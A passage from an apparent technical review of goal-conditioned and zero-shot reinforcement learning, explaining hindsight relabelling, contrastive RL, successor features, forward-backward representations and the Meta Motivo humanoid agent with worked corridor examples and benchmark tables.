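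The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a point beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it, although the researchers started half the training attempts at lifting with the box already in the gripper. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with small errors added to its observations.

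Agents that practised on many targets learnt faster than agents that practised on only one, even when the researchers cared about only that one. When the researchers tried several simple rewards based on distance in place of the success-or-failure reward, the algorithm failed on every task, with or without relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that these rewards differed too much from the real test of success, and that some agents learnt not to touch the box because they were penalised for moving it the wrong way. In these experiments, the reward that was easiest to state was also better to learn from, though the researchers did not try the more elaborate shaped rewards that others had used for similar tasks.

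Substitute goals worked best when they were states that the agent reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight substitutes for each step. Using more made performance worse because it left too few examples with the original goals. States drawn at random from all of training worked worst. The more recent *GCHR* (2025) still draws its substitute goals from later in the same attempt.

Relabelling provides practice only at reaching places the agent gets to. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) identifies this as relabelling's main weakness, since the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with distance. An agent that starts in the middle of a 101-cell corridor would at first get plenty of practice at reaching nearby cells and none at reaching the ends. As it masters nearby cells, it can start exploring from farther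 out, but the relabelling rule doesn't make it do so.

### Choosing goals at the right difficulty

Training also requires a way to choose the goals that the agent attempts in step 1. If they are too hard, every attempt fails, and if they are too easy, the agent has nothing left to learn. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to propose goals of intermediate difficulty, which they defined as those the agent currently reaches between 10% and 90% of the time.

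After each round of practice, the algorithm labels each goal as suitable or unsuitable according to how often the agent reached it. It then trains two more networks against each other. The discriminator learns to recognise suitable goals, and the generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator classifies as suitable. The agent practises on the new goals together with some old ones, so that it doesn't forget them. In the long corridor, the generator would first propose cells near the middle and move outwards as the agent improved. Florensa and colleagues applied the method to a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach positions in an open space and in a U-shaped maze. They report that it considerably reduced the experience needed to learn all the reachable goals.

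The method doesn't require a person to plan the course of training, but it assumes that an agent trained on enough goals in one area can reach the others in that area (interpolation) and will occasionally reach goals just outside it (a weak form of extrapolation). Occasional success is enough during training because the agent can build on it with further training. When a person asks for a distant goal after training has finished, the agent can no longer improve in this way.

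### Learning without a reward function

Hindsight relabelling still uses a reward, even if that reward only tests whether the agent has reached its goal. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes the reward. The agent instead learns to tell which future states followed from an action.

The algorithm makes a true example by pairing a state s and action a from a recorded attempt with a state g from later in the same attempt. It picks nearer states more often. With a discount factor of 0.9, it picks the state one step later with probability 0.1, two steps later with probability 0.09, and so on. To make a false example, it pairs the same state and action with a future state drawn at random from the recordings. A network called the critic gives each pair a score f(s, a, g), and training raises the scores of true examples and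 lowers those of false ones. The critic has the same two-part form as Schaul and colleagues' second design, with one network for the state and action and another for the future state.

The best possible critic turns out to contain a value function. Let p(g | s, a) be the probability of drawing g as a true future of s and a, and let p(g) be the probability of drawing it at random. If the critic sees equal numbers of true and false examples, the chance that a given pair is true is

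p(g | s, a) / [p(g | s, a) + p(g)].

The critic's score stands for a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ). The best critic makes these two quantities equal, which gives

eᶠ = p(g | s, a) / p(g).

The score therefore measures how much more likely the agent is to be at g after this action than at a random moment. For a given goal, p(g) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that p(g | s, a) is a Q-value for a reward equal to 1 − γ times the probability of being at the goal on the next step. Nobody has to write or calculate this reward. A second network, the policy, learns to choose actions with high scores.

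Suppose the corridor agent has wandered at random for a long time, turning back at the ends, and has spent 12.5% of its time in cell 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, cell 5 makes up 15.6% of the true futures after a move right from cell 3, but only 8.1% after a move left. The best critic therefore gives ratios of 1.25 and 0.64, so the agent moves right from cell 3 when told to reach cell 5. It has learnt this without receiving any reward.

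However, these probabilities describe the behaviour that produced the recordings, not the best possible behaviour. An action may score badly only because the agent followed it with poor ones. The full algorithm therefore cycles through training the critic, improving the policy and collecting new attempts. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that each round yields a policy at least nearly as good as the last. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a perfect critic and a filter that discards certain misleading examples. The filter sometimes lowered performance, so they left it out of their main experiments, and so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested there.

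They compared the contrastive method with hindsight relabelling, imitation of relabelled attempts and a method that predicts future states directly. When the agents received exact positions, only the contrastive method solved the hardest task, moving an object from one bin to another. The prediction method did best at steering a four-legged robot through a maze, where the goal was just two coordinates. When the agents saw only images, the contrastive method succeeded in fewer than half its attempts at pushing an object and at moving one between bins, but the other methods made no progress on either task.

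### Joining separate recordings and reaching distant goals

In these experiments the agent could usually collect its own experience. In a stricter test, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and must then reach targets by routes that no single recording contains. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this, with 85 datasets of reward-free recordings covering mazes, robot manipulation and drawing. Each environment has five fixed pairs of starting and target states, which are varied slightly at random. After training, the agent tries to get from each start to its target, and its score is the average success rate.

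Most of the mazes have two main sets of recordings. In the first, a capable but imperfect controller walks to one random place after another, so many recordings cover long distances. In the second, each recording covers at most four cells of the maze, and the agent may have to join up to eight recordings to reach a target much farther away than any one of them covers. The table gives success rates for the contrastive method and for HIQL, a hierarchical method in which one level of the policy picks nearby subgoals and another moves the agent towards them.

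| Robot and maze | Contrastive, long recordings | HIQL, long recordings | Contrastive, short recordings | HIQL, short recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 95% | 96% | 53% | 94% |
| Four-legged, large | 83% | 91% | 11% | 67% |
| Four-legged, giant | 16% | 65% | 0% | 2% |
| Humanoid, medium | 60% | 89% | 36% | 88% |
| Humanoid, large | 24% | 49% | 4% | 28% |
| Humanoid, giant | 3% | 12% | 0% | 3% |

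HIQL joins short recordings well in the medium mazes, but no method that Park and colleagues tested succeeded more than 3% of the time in the giant ones with these two robots. The giant mazes are hard in any case, since the longest journeys take about 1,000 steps for the four-legged robot and 3,000 for the humanoid. But the task becomes much harder when the agent has to assemble the route itself, with HIQL's success rate in the same maze falling from 65% to 2%.

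The contrastive method is worse at joining recordings because each of its true examples comes from a single recording. Suppose one corridor recording runs from cell 1 to cell 3 and another from cell 3 to cell 5. No true example connects cell 1 with cell 5, so the critic has no direct evidence that one leads to the other. An algorithm that estimates the best possible values can learn from the second recording that cell 3 is worth 0.81 for goal 5, then use the first to work out that cell 1 is worth 0.66. Park and colleagues draw the same distinction between the two kinds of method.

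A third method, quasimetric reinforcement learning, builds this reasoning into the network by treating values as distances, so the distance from A to C can never be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. When Park and colleagues replaced the robot with a simple moving point, this method reached 50% of targets in the giant maze from short recordings, while the other five methods reached none. With the four-legged robot, it also reached none. Joining routes is therefore possible at this distance, but the methods couldn't do it while also controlling a complicated body.

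Chance events cause a different kind of error. One maze is the same size as the large one but has teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, which may be a dead end. With long recordings and the four-legged robot, HIQL's success rate was 42% in this maze and 91% in the ordinary one. The contrastive method's success rate fell less, from 83% to 53%. Park and colleagues explain that HIQL tends to treat lucky outcomes as if the agent could rely on them.

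Tasks with several objects test agents on new combinations of object states more than on distant goals. In one, a robot arm must arrange cubes after training on recordings of random pick-and-place movements. When the agent received exact positions instead of images, the best success rate was 68% with one cube, 40% with two, 4% with three and zero with four. In another, the arm must produce a given colour pattern by pressing buttons, each of which changes its own colour and those of its neighbours. Again without images, the best method solved 95% of the tasks on a 3 × 3 board but 12% on a 4 × 6 board, which has nearly 17 million possible patterns.

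Park and colleagues deliberately made some tasks too hard for existing methods, so low scores on them don't show how hard it is to reach a target state on average. The results also cover six methods available when they built the benchmark. On the other hand, the targets in the main maze tests lie in areas that the recordings cover. The agent has to make a new journey to a place that appears in its data, which is easier than the fourth-room test.

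Larger networks can improve on such results. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained the contrastive method with up to 1,024 layers, where most work in reinforcement learning uses two to five. Their agents explored simulated movement and manipulation tasks from scratch, without rewards or demonstrations. Performance rose by a factor of 2 to 50, and the deeper networks succeeded more often and also learnt different kinds of behaviour. The largest gains must come from tasks where the shallow networks did very badly. Better performance at reaching commanded goals does not by itself show that an agent can reach goals beyond its experience. But the result does suggest that some earlier failures came from small networks and not from the method or the goal format. Every recorded state can serve as a training goal, which helps by giving a very large network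 many goals to train on.

### What a target state leaves out

Target states appeal to people mainly because success is easy to recognise. Florensa and colleagues observe that it may be hard to tell whether an agent in a maze is getting closer to its goal, but easy to tell when it has arrived. The person specifying the goal also doesn't need to know how to reach it.

It is difficult to decide how much of the state a goal should include. Park and colleagues use the complete state, so a target in a maze specifies the position of the robot's legs as well as its place on the floor. They chose this because it requires no knowledge of the particular environment and lets the agent train on any recording. But a person who wants the robot in a certain corner probably doesn't care about its legs. Similarly, a photograph of a tidy room also specifies the daylight and the position of the curtains. The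 benchmark avoids penalising the agent for such details by checking only the part of the state that somebody chose as relevant, such as the robot's location.

Andrychowicz and colleagues made that decision before training. Their goals specified only the position of the box or puck, and pushing or lifting succeeded if the object ended within 7 centimetres of the target. This is closer to what a person would mean, but it requires more work from the designer, who has to choose the relevant features and the tolerance for each kind of task.

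Leaving details out of a goal can also do harm. For example, an agent asked only to put a cup on the table might knock over a vase. A complete target state would rule this out because it includes the unbroken vase, but it would also fix the position of everything else in the room. Neither goal specifies which details the person cares about.

An algorithm can do better with images than with exact positions, even though images contain more irrelevant detail. In the single-cube task, HIQL succeeded 89% of the time with images and 15% with exact positions. However, Park and colleagues had chosen the colours and made the robot arm transparent so that the images would be easy to interpret. A user's own photographs would be harder to interpret. With images of the humanoid in a maze, no method succeeded more than 1% of the time.

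Some requests can't be fully described by a final state. If the corridor agent must reach cell 5 without entering cell 2, its final position doesn't show whether it obeyed. "Keep walking up and down the corridor" has no final state, because stopping in any cell is a failure. "Get there using as little energy as possible" does have one, but these methods usually train the agent to take the quickest route, even when moving more slowly would save energy.

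A designer can work around some of these limits by adding information to the state. If the state recorded whether the agent had entered cell 2, the target could be "cell 5, with cell 2 never entered". The state could likewise include a meter of energy used, but the person would have to know what reading is achievable to set a target. The designer would also have to foresee each such request before training. To ask for something nobody foresaw, the person needs a way to score the states along the route as well as the last one. Forward-backward representations make this possible because they accept reward functions as well as target states.

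## How can one agent be prepared for any reward function?

A policy's return depends on which states it visits and the rewards it gets there. A new goal changes only the rewards, so an agent that has already learnt which states its policies visit can evaluate them for the new goal without trying them again. Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation, which stores this information, in 1993. Most reward-general agents, which train before anyone has chosen their task, still build on it.

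### Separating the route from the reward

The successor representation of a policy gives, for each starting state, the discounted time the policy will spend in every state. In the corridor, suppose the agent now receives a reward for the cell it occupies at every step, including the first, and the episode never ends. With the same discount factor of 0.9, staying forever in a cell with reward 1 gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that goes right from cell 3 and stays at the end is in cell 3 at step 0, in cell 4 at step 1 and in cell 5 from then on. Its discounted time in cell 5 is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1.

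| Policy, starting in cell 3 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right and stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Go left and stay | 8.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To evaluate a policy for a new reward function, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward for that cell and adds the results. If the reward is 1 in cell 5 and −2 in cell 4, going right returns 8.1 − 1.8 = 6.3. If the reward in cell 4 drops to −10, going right returns 8.1 − 9 = −0.9, so going left, which returns 0, is better.

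This table would be far too large for a robot, which may never be in exactly the same state twice. The successor measure extends the idea to such cases by giving the discounted time a policy will spend in any region of states after a given action in a given state. Successor features make the table smaller by recording only chosen properties of the states.

### Successor features

In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w, where φ lists the features measured at the current step and w lists their weights. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted sums of those features after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The policy's Q-value for any weights w is then ψ(s, a) · w.

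For example, suppose the corridor agent has two features, one that equals 1 when it is in cell 5 and one that equals 1 when it moves. Going right from cell 3 gives successor features of 8.1 and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If being in cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and each move carries a penalty of 0.5, the return is 8.1 − 0.95 = 7.15. Whenever the person changes the penalty, the agent needs only one multiplication and one addition to re-evaluate the policy.

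An action's successor features ψ equal the current measurements plus γ times the successor features of the next step. Values are related to rewards in the same way, so any algorithm that learns values from rewards can learn ψ by treating each measurement as a reward.

Choosing the features is the difficult part. No weights on the two features above can express a reward for being in cell 4. One feature per cell would be enough for the corridor, but an agent in a continuous space would need infinitely many to reach every point. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019), which calls w a "task vector", lists where the features come from as a fundamental question to answer before using the approach.

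In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) suggested using the rewards of earlier tasks as the features. If enough of those tasks are independent, any reward that the original features could express is also a weighted sum of the earlier rewards. The successor features are then ordinary Q-values, one for each earlier task. The designer can then ask, more concretely, whether the tasks people will want are roughly mixtures of the earlier ones.

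### Improving on a library of policies

Successor features evaluate existing policies, but a new goal may need a policy that the agent doesn't have. Suppose the agent's policy library contains only "go left and stay" and "go right and stay", and only cell 4 gives a reward, of 1 per step. From cell 3, going right returns 0.9, because the agent passes through cell 4 once, and going left returns 0.

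The agent can do better with generalised policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues introduced along with successor features. In each state, the agent considers every action, assumes that it will follow the best library policy afterwards, and takes the action with the highest estimate:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a),

where Qᵢ is the Q-value of library policy i for the new reward. In the table, the first number in each bracket is the return from following "go right" after the action, and the second is the return from following "go left".

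| Action | In cell 3 | In cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 × max(0.81, 0) = 0.73 | 1 + 0.9 × max(0.9, 0) = 1.81 |
| Stay | 0.9 × max(0.9, 0) = 0.81 | 1 + 0.9 × max(1, 1) = 1.90 |
| Right | 0.9 × max(1, 1) = 0.90 | 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 0.9) = 1.81 |

The agent moves right from cell 3 to cell 4. There its best action is to stay, and because it repeats the calculation at every step, it stays forever. Its return from cell 3 is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.0, ten times that of the best library policy. No policy can do better, even though neither library policy ever stops in cell 4.

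Barreto and colleagues proved that the new policy is at least as good as every policy in the library from every state, provided the Q-values are exact, but it isn't necessarily optimal. Suppose cell 1 is now also worth 0.6 per step. From cell 3, going left and staying returns 0.6 × 8.1 = 4.86. The agent estimates that moving right returns only 4.84, because the best any library policy can do afterwards is collect one reward in cell 4 and walk back to cell 1. The agent therefore goes left and earns 4.86, when it could have earned 9.0.

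A second theorem limits the loss by how far the new task's weights are from those of the nearest task in the library. If w is the new task's weights, wⱼ those of a library task and ε the largest error in the Q-values, the loss is at most

2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε),

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list. This formalises the idea that an agent should do well on a task if it has solved a similar one, but the guarantee can be very loose. With one feature per cell and a library trained on rewards in cells 1 and 5, a reward in cell 4 is at a distance of about 1.41 from both. The bound is then 20 × 1.41 ≈ 28, although the largest possible return is 10 and the actual loss is zero. The 2018 paper extended the result to rewards that the features can't express exactly, with an extra term for the mismatch.

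In the first experiments, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting or avoiding three kinds of object on the way to a goal. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and gave the objects new values. The average return with successor features was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which did about twice as well as learning each task separately. The agent kept learning during each task, so these are not zero-shot results.

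A test with a simulated two-joint arm came closer to zero-shot performance. The agent practised on four of 12 target positions. As it learnt each one, it also improved on the other targets, including the eight it never practised on. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had specified the test goals before training.

### One network for all the weights

A library also becomes slower to search as it grows. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) replaces the library with a single network, ψ(s, a, w), which takes the task weights w as input and predicts the successor features of the best policy for those weights. The agent chooses the action with the highest ψ(s, a, w) · w.

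During training, the algorithm draws random weights, finds the action that the network currently prefers in the next state, and adjusts the network's prediction towards the current features plus γ times the next prediction. It repeats this for many weights and recorded steps. When a person later supplies new weights, the network has to interpolate between those it was trained on, as the universal value functions of Schaul and colleagues do between goals. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) notes that if the policy for a task is the one that solves it best, ψ(s, a, w) · w is a universal value function with the weights as its goal. The difference is that the network predicts future features, and a dot product with the weights then gives the value.

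This removes the search, but someone still has to choose the features. Many systems learn them with a separate objective, and Di Ventura and colleagues point out that features learned this way aren't guaranteed to be suitable for predicting successor features. They describe a 2026 method, TD-JEPA, that trains the features and the predictions together. Forward-backward representations instead learn to predict future states, so the designer doesn't have to choose features.

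### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning two networks from recordings without rewards. The forward network F(s, a, z) describes the future after taking action a in state s and then following the policy for task vector z. The backward network B(s⁺) describes how an agent can come to be in state s⁺. Both produce lists of d numbers. (The original version of B also takes an action as input, which matters only when the reward depends on the action.)

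Let ρ(s⁺) be the share of the recordings spent in state s⁺. The two networks must satisfy two conditions for every z:

- The policy π_z chooses the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.
- The discounted time that π_z spends in s⁺ after action a in state s equals F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) × ρ(s⁺).

The second condition writes the successor measure as a product of two parts, one for the present and one for the future state. To get the Q-value of π_z for a reward function r, the agent multiplies the time spent in each state by its reward and adds the results. F(s, a, z) is the same in every term, so it can come outside the sum:

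Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s⁺) r(s⁺) B(s⁺) = F(s, a, z) · E[r(s)B(s)].

The average E[r(s)B(s)] over the recorded states is a list of d numbers that depends on the reward but not on the policy. Touati and Ollivier use it as the task vector, z_r. The policy π_z with z = z_r then has Q-values F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, and it chooses the action that maximises them. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own Q-values is optimal, so this policy is optimal for the reward r, and the same holds for every bounded reward function.

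If the reward depends only on the cell, five numbers are enough for an exact solution in the corridor. Suppose the recordings cover all cells equally, and let B(s⁺) have a 5 in the position for cell s⁺ and zeros elsewhere. Then z_r is the list of rewards for the five cells, and F is a row of discounted times like those in the first table. For a reward of 1 in cell 4, z_r = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). From cell 3, F · z_r is 9.0 for moving right, 8.1 for staying one step and 7.29 for moving left first, so the agent moves right. F already contains this policy, whereas with generalised policy improvement the agent had to build it from two others.

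In a larger environment, d must be much smaller than the number of states, and the networks can only approximate the successor measure. The training algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a random task vector z, a recorded step from s to s′ under action a, and an unrelated state s⁺ from the recordings.
2. Find the action a′ that π_z would take in s′.
3. Adjust F and B to reduce the loss

L = [F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z) · B̄(s⁺)]² − 2 F(s, a, z) · B(s).

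The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target steady. The squared term makes the prediction from s match γ times the prediction from one step later. If this were the only term, F and B could minimise it by always being zero. The last term prevents this by raising the prediction for the agent's current state, which always counts as a visit. An additional loss fixes the scale of B, because otherwise B could double and F halve without changing the predictions.

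The algorithm can learn from every recorded step, because each step reaches some state, so it doesn't depend on rare successes. The training still involves goals of a kind, since each random z corresponds to a random reward function and the agent learns to act well for it. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore call the training "pseudo reward-free". If a person's reward function is unlike the random ones, the network has to generalise.

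The guarantee also weakens as the approximation gets worse. Touati and Ollivier proved that if F · B is wrong by ε on average, the loss is at most 3ε times the largest possible return. With a discount factor of 0.9, the quantity that F · B estimates averages 10, so a 1% error makes ε equal to 0.1 and allows a loss of up to 30% of that return. With a factor of 0.99, the quantity averages 100, and the same percentage error leaves no guarantee. Actual losses may be much smaller, as with the bound for libraries. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) tries a simpler version that learns the successor measure of only the policy that made the recordings, then improves on that policy once, without a guarantee of optimality.

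### What forward-backward agents could do

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, with a simulated robot arm, and in the video game Ms. Pacman, where the agent had to avoid monsters to reach any of 148 target positions. They compared it with a standard algorithm trained specifically to reach target positions. Performance improved as d increased, and at the best setting the forward-backward agent matched the specialised one in each environment. In Ms. Pacman, the specialised algorithm learnt nothing until they added hindsight relabelling, and even then it learnt more slowly than the forward-backward agent.

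After training, the paper tests the agent on tasks that the specialised one could not accept, such as reaching a target while avoiding certain areas, going to the nearer of two targets, and ignoring a small reward nearby for a larger one far away. It shows successful routes but no success rates, so the results show that the method can handle such goals, but not how reliably.

About 100 numbers were enough to navigate in Ms. Pacman, where the agent sees only the screen, partly because B was trained on the agent's position alone. This made learning easier and still allowed any reward based on position, but rewards could no longer depend on anything else on the screen. A designer who knows roughly what people will ask for can therefore make the agent's task easier by ruling out other requests.

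A short task vector also blurs the reward, because the agent treats any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero. Touati and Ollivier expect local detail to disappear before broad patterns do. In a maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. That would be acceptable if the task were to go to the kitchen, but not if it were to put a key in a lock.

The recordings an agent learns from also limit what it can do. Touati and Ollivier assume a good exploration strategy, and in their experiments the agent could collect new experience while it trained. With a fixed and limited dataset, the network may give high values to actions it has never seen, and no new experience can correct them. Jeen (2024) demonstrated this in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* by removing every leftward movement from a set of maze recordings. The standard forward-backward agent overestimated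 the missing actions and reached neither of its two targets. A version that penalised high values for unseen actions reached both.

### From a target state to a task vector

The same agent can pursue a target state without further training. If only one state, g, has a reward, the average E[r(s)B(s)] is a multiple of B(g). Scaling the task vector this way doesn't change which policy is best, so we can use B(g) as the task vector. In the corridor, B(5) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 5), which leads to the same behaviour as (0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

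Task vectors can also be added and subtracted. Touati and Ollivier express "reach g, but keep out of h" as B(g) − λB(h), where λ sets how bad it is to enter h, and "go to whichever of g and h is nearer" as B(g) + B(h). The combined vector describes a new reward function, and F supplies the policy for it. Adding the two goals' Q-values instead would not work, because the sum would describe an agent that visits both targets at once.

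This covers one of the requests that a target state alone could not express, reaching cell 5 without entering cell 2. The person still has to choose λ, and if it is too small, the agent may take a short cut through the forbidden state. Goals that depend on the agent's history, such as "always move in the same direction", still can't be expressed unless the designer adds that history to the state.

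### Encoding the reward directly

Other methods skip the successor measure. They turn the reward function into a task vector, then train a policy and value function that take this vector as an input, just as a goal-conditioned agent takes its goal as an input.

Functional reward encoding, which Frans and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a sample of states paired with their rewards. As Di Ventura and colleagues describe it, one network compresses the sample into a short vector, regardless of the order of the pairs, and a second network predicts rewards from that vector. The training rewards come from reaching a target, from weighted sums of features, and from random neural networks. After the encoder is trained, the policy and value networks learn to maximise these rewards given the vector. The method doesn't assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, but it relies on the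 training rewards resembling what people will ask for.

Hilbert representations, which Park, Kreiman and Levine introduced in the same year, use a map of the environment in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. Each task vector z is a direction on the map, and the agent earns reward for moving in that direction: r_z = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where φ(s) is the position of state s on the map. Given a new reward function, the agent looks for the direction whose rewards match that function most closely.

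In the corridor, the cell numbers form such a map, and the possible instructions are "go right" and "go left", with different strengths. A reward in cell 5 leads to "go right". If the recordings contain every action equally often in each cell, a reward in cell 4 leads to no instruction, because moves right and left cancel out. A compact and orderly encoding therefore makes learning easier but can leave out a goal that takes one short sentence to state.

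### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the gap between an agent's policy and the best one into three parts. Inference error arises when the agent can't exactly recover the best policy from its representation, for instance because its library is too small. Reward error arises when the task vector represents a slightly different reward function from the person's. Approximation error arises when the networks learn their predictions imperfectly because of limited data or capacity.

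Universal successor features have no inference error, since they provide a policy for every set of weights. Forward-backward representations have no explicit reward error, because they don't assume that the reward is a weighted sum of given features. They can still lose details of the reward when d is too small, because the factorisation then can't reproduce the successor measure exactly. Di Ventura and colleagues count this loss as inference error. Direct encoders avoid inference error but may give different reward functions the same vector, and no single policy can then be right for all of them.

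The researchers compared the errors on a four-room grid with 104 cells, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. This grid is small enough to calculate optimal policies and successor measures exactly. For the methods based on successor features, they divided the grid into blocks, with one feature for each block, and made the blocks smaller as d increased.

| Method | Inference error as d grows | Reward error as d grows | Approximation error as d grows |
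|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with a library | Rises, and dominates at large d | Falls to zero | Smallest of the three methods |
| Universal successor features | None | Falls to zero | Larger, and rises |
| Forward-backward | Falls, but dominates | None | Larger, and rises |

Smaller blocks let the features express more reward functions, so the reward error disappears. But the same number of library policies must cover a much wider range of tasks, so the distance from a task to the nearest policy grows. A single network avoids that problem by generalising between tasks, but generalising becomes harder as the range widens. The total error was similar for all three methods, and Di Ventura and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch".

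That conclusion applies most clearly to this setting, because the model that generalised across tasks was a simple formula with one component per training task. A large neural network might generalise better or worse. The experiment still helps to decide what to change when an agent fails. Adding policies to a library won't help if the features can't express the reward, and a longer task vector may make the agent perform worse if its network already generalises poorly.

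### What the person has to supply

With all these methods, the person can supply the reward as a rule that a program can apply to any state. The agent then calculates the reward for a sample of stored states and averages r(s)B(s), or finds the weights that fit best. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, give the usual least-squares formula:

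z_r = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ(s)r(s)].

The first factor corrects for features that are correlated or have different scales. If the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, as the extra loss on B encourages, this factor disappears and the formula becomes the average used by Touati and Ollivier. Bendib and colleagues use task vectors of 50 numbers.

If nobody can write a rule, the person can label a sample of states with rewards. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023), the agent fits the task vector to such a labelled dataset. A task vector of 50 numbers needs at least 50 labelled states for a unique fit, and more if the labels are noisy. This is far fewer than the steps in an ordinary training run, but the sample can miss rare rewards. If one state in 10,000 has a reward and the person labels 1,000 at random, there is a 90% chance that every label is zero. The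 task vector is then zero too, and the agent has no reason to prefer any action. In that case, it would be better for the person to point to the rewarded state and let the agent use B directly.

If the agent uses the simple average, the labelled states must also follow the same distribution as the training data. Suppose cell 4 is worth 0.5 and cell 5 is worth 1, so the agent should go to cell 5. If cell 4 appears three times as often among the labelled states as it did in training, and cell 5 appears as often as it did in training, the agent treats cell 4 as worth 1.5 and stops there. Least squares avoids this error when the features can express the reward exactly and the labels cover enough states.

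Writing a reward function is still as error-prone as Booth and colleagues found, and an agent that accepts any reward function will also accept a mistaken one. But mistakes are quicker to correct, because the person can change the reward, wait for the agent to recalculate a short list of numbers, and watch the new behaviour without repeating the full training run that Roy objected to.

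## How well do reward-general agents perform on rewards they never saw?

In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2023), Touati, Rapin and Ollivier asked whether agents can perform well on rewards they never saw in training. At the time, researchers usually trained forward-backward agents on fixed data collected by a separate exploration program. According to *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025), such agents did well in simple environments but struggled to control bodies that have many joints and fall over easily. That paper's agent, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated human body with 23 moving parts.

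### Adding human movement to the training

A humanoid that explores without guidance is unlikely to find much useful behaviour. Also, a task vector of limited length can represent only some policies, and forward-backward training does little to favour the useful ones. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that agents could collapse to a few policies that did badly on the tasks people cared about.

They therefore added motion capture, which records how people's bodies move. They trained on 8,902 motions, about 29 hours of walking, dancing, household activity and so on, and kept another 990 for testing. The recordings contain body positions but not the commands that would produce them, so the agent can't simply copy actions. Training adds four steps to the usual forward-backward updates:

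1. Average B(s) over a short stretch of a recorded motion. The result is a task vector whose policy should pass through the same states.
2. Let the agent act in the simulator with many different task vectors, and store what happens.
3. Train a discriminator to tell recorded human states from the agent's states, given the task vector that goes with each.
4. Train the policy to choose actions with a high F(s, a, z) · z, plus a bonus for reaching states that the discriminator classifies as human.

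About 60% of the training task vectors come from recorded human motions, 20% from states the agent has reached, and 20% from random directions.

Both the human recordings and the forward-backward training mattered. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed F · z from the fourth step, leaving only the bonus for human-like states, the agent did worse at maximising rewards and at following motions. They also trained a different forward-backward agent on all 30 million steps of experience that their agent had collected, without letting it act for itself, and it did substantially worse than theirs.

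### How Meta Motivo compared with specialised agents

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested three kinds of task. For the first, they wrote 45 reward functions for behaviours such as walking, jumping, crouching and raising the arms. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and an episode has 300 steps, so the return can't exceed 300. For the second, the agent had to reach 50 target poses, and succeeded if it came close enough at any point in the episode. For the third, it had to follow a recorded motion and stay within a set distance of it throughout.

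The table compares Meta Motivo with agents trained separately for each task. It also includes a goal-conditioned agent, which accepts poses but not reward functions, and ASE, an earlier zero-shot method that uses motion capture.

| Agent | Average return on rewards | Poses reached | Test motions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent for each task | 249.7 | 98% | 94% |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | 151.7 | 48% | 83% |
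| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | 179.9 | 66% | 84% |
| ASE | 105.7 | 22% | 40% |
| Goal-conditioned agent | – | 44% | 91% |

On rewards, the smaller version of Meta Motivo earned 61% of what the specialised agents earned, and the larger one 72%. The comparison slightly favours the specialised agents, because Tirinzoni and colleagues used their best result from five training runs for each reward and pose, but averaged Meta Motivo's results over five runs. Each specialised agent also needed its own training, while Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds to score a sample of stored states with the new reward, calculate a task vector and run the episode.

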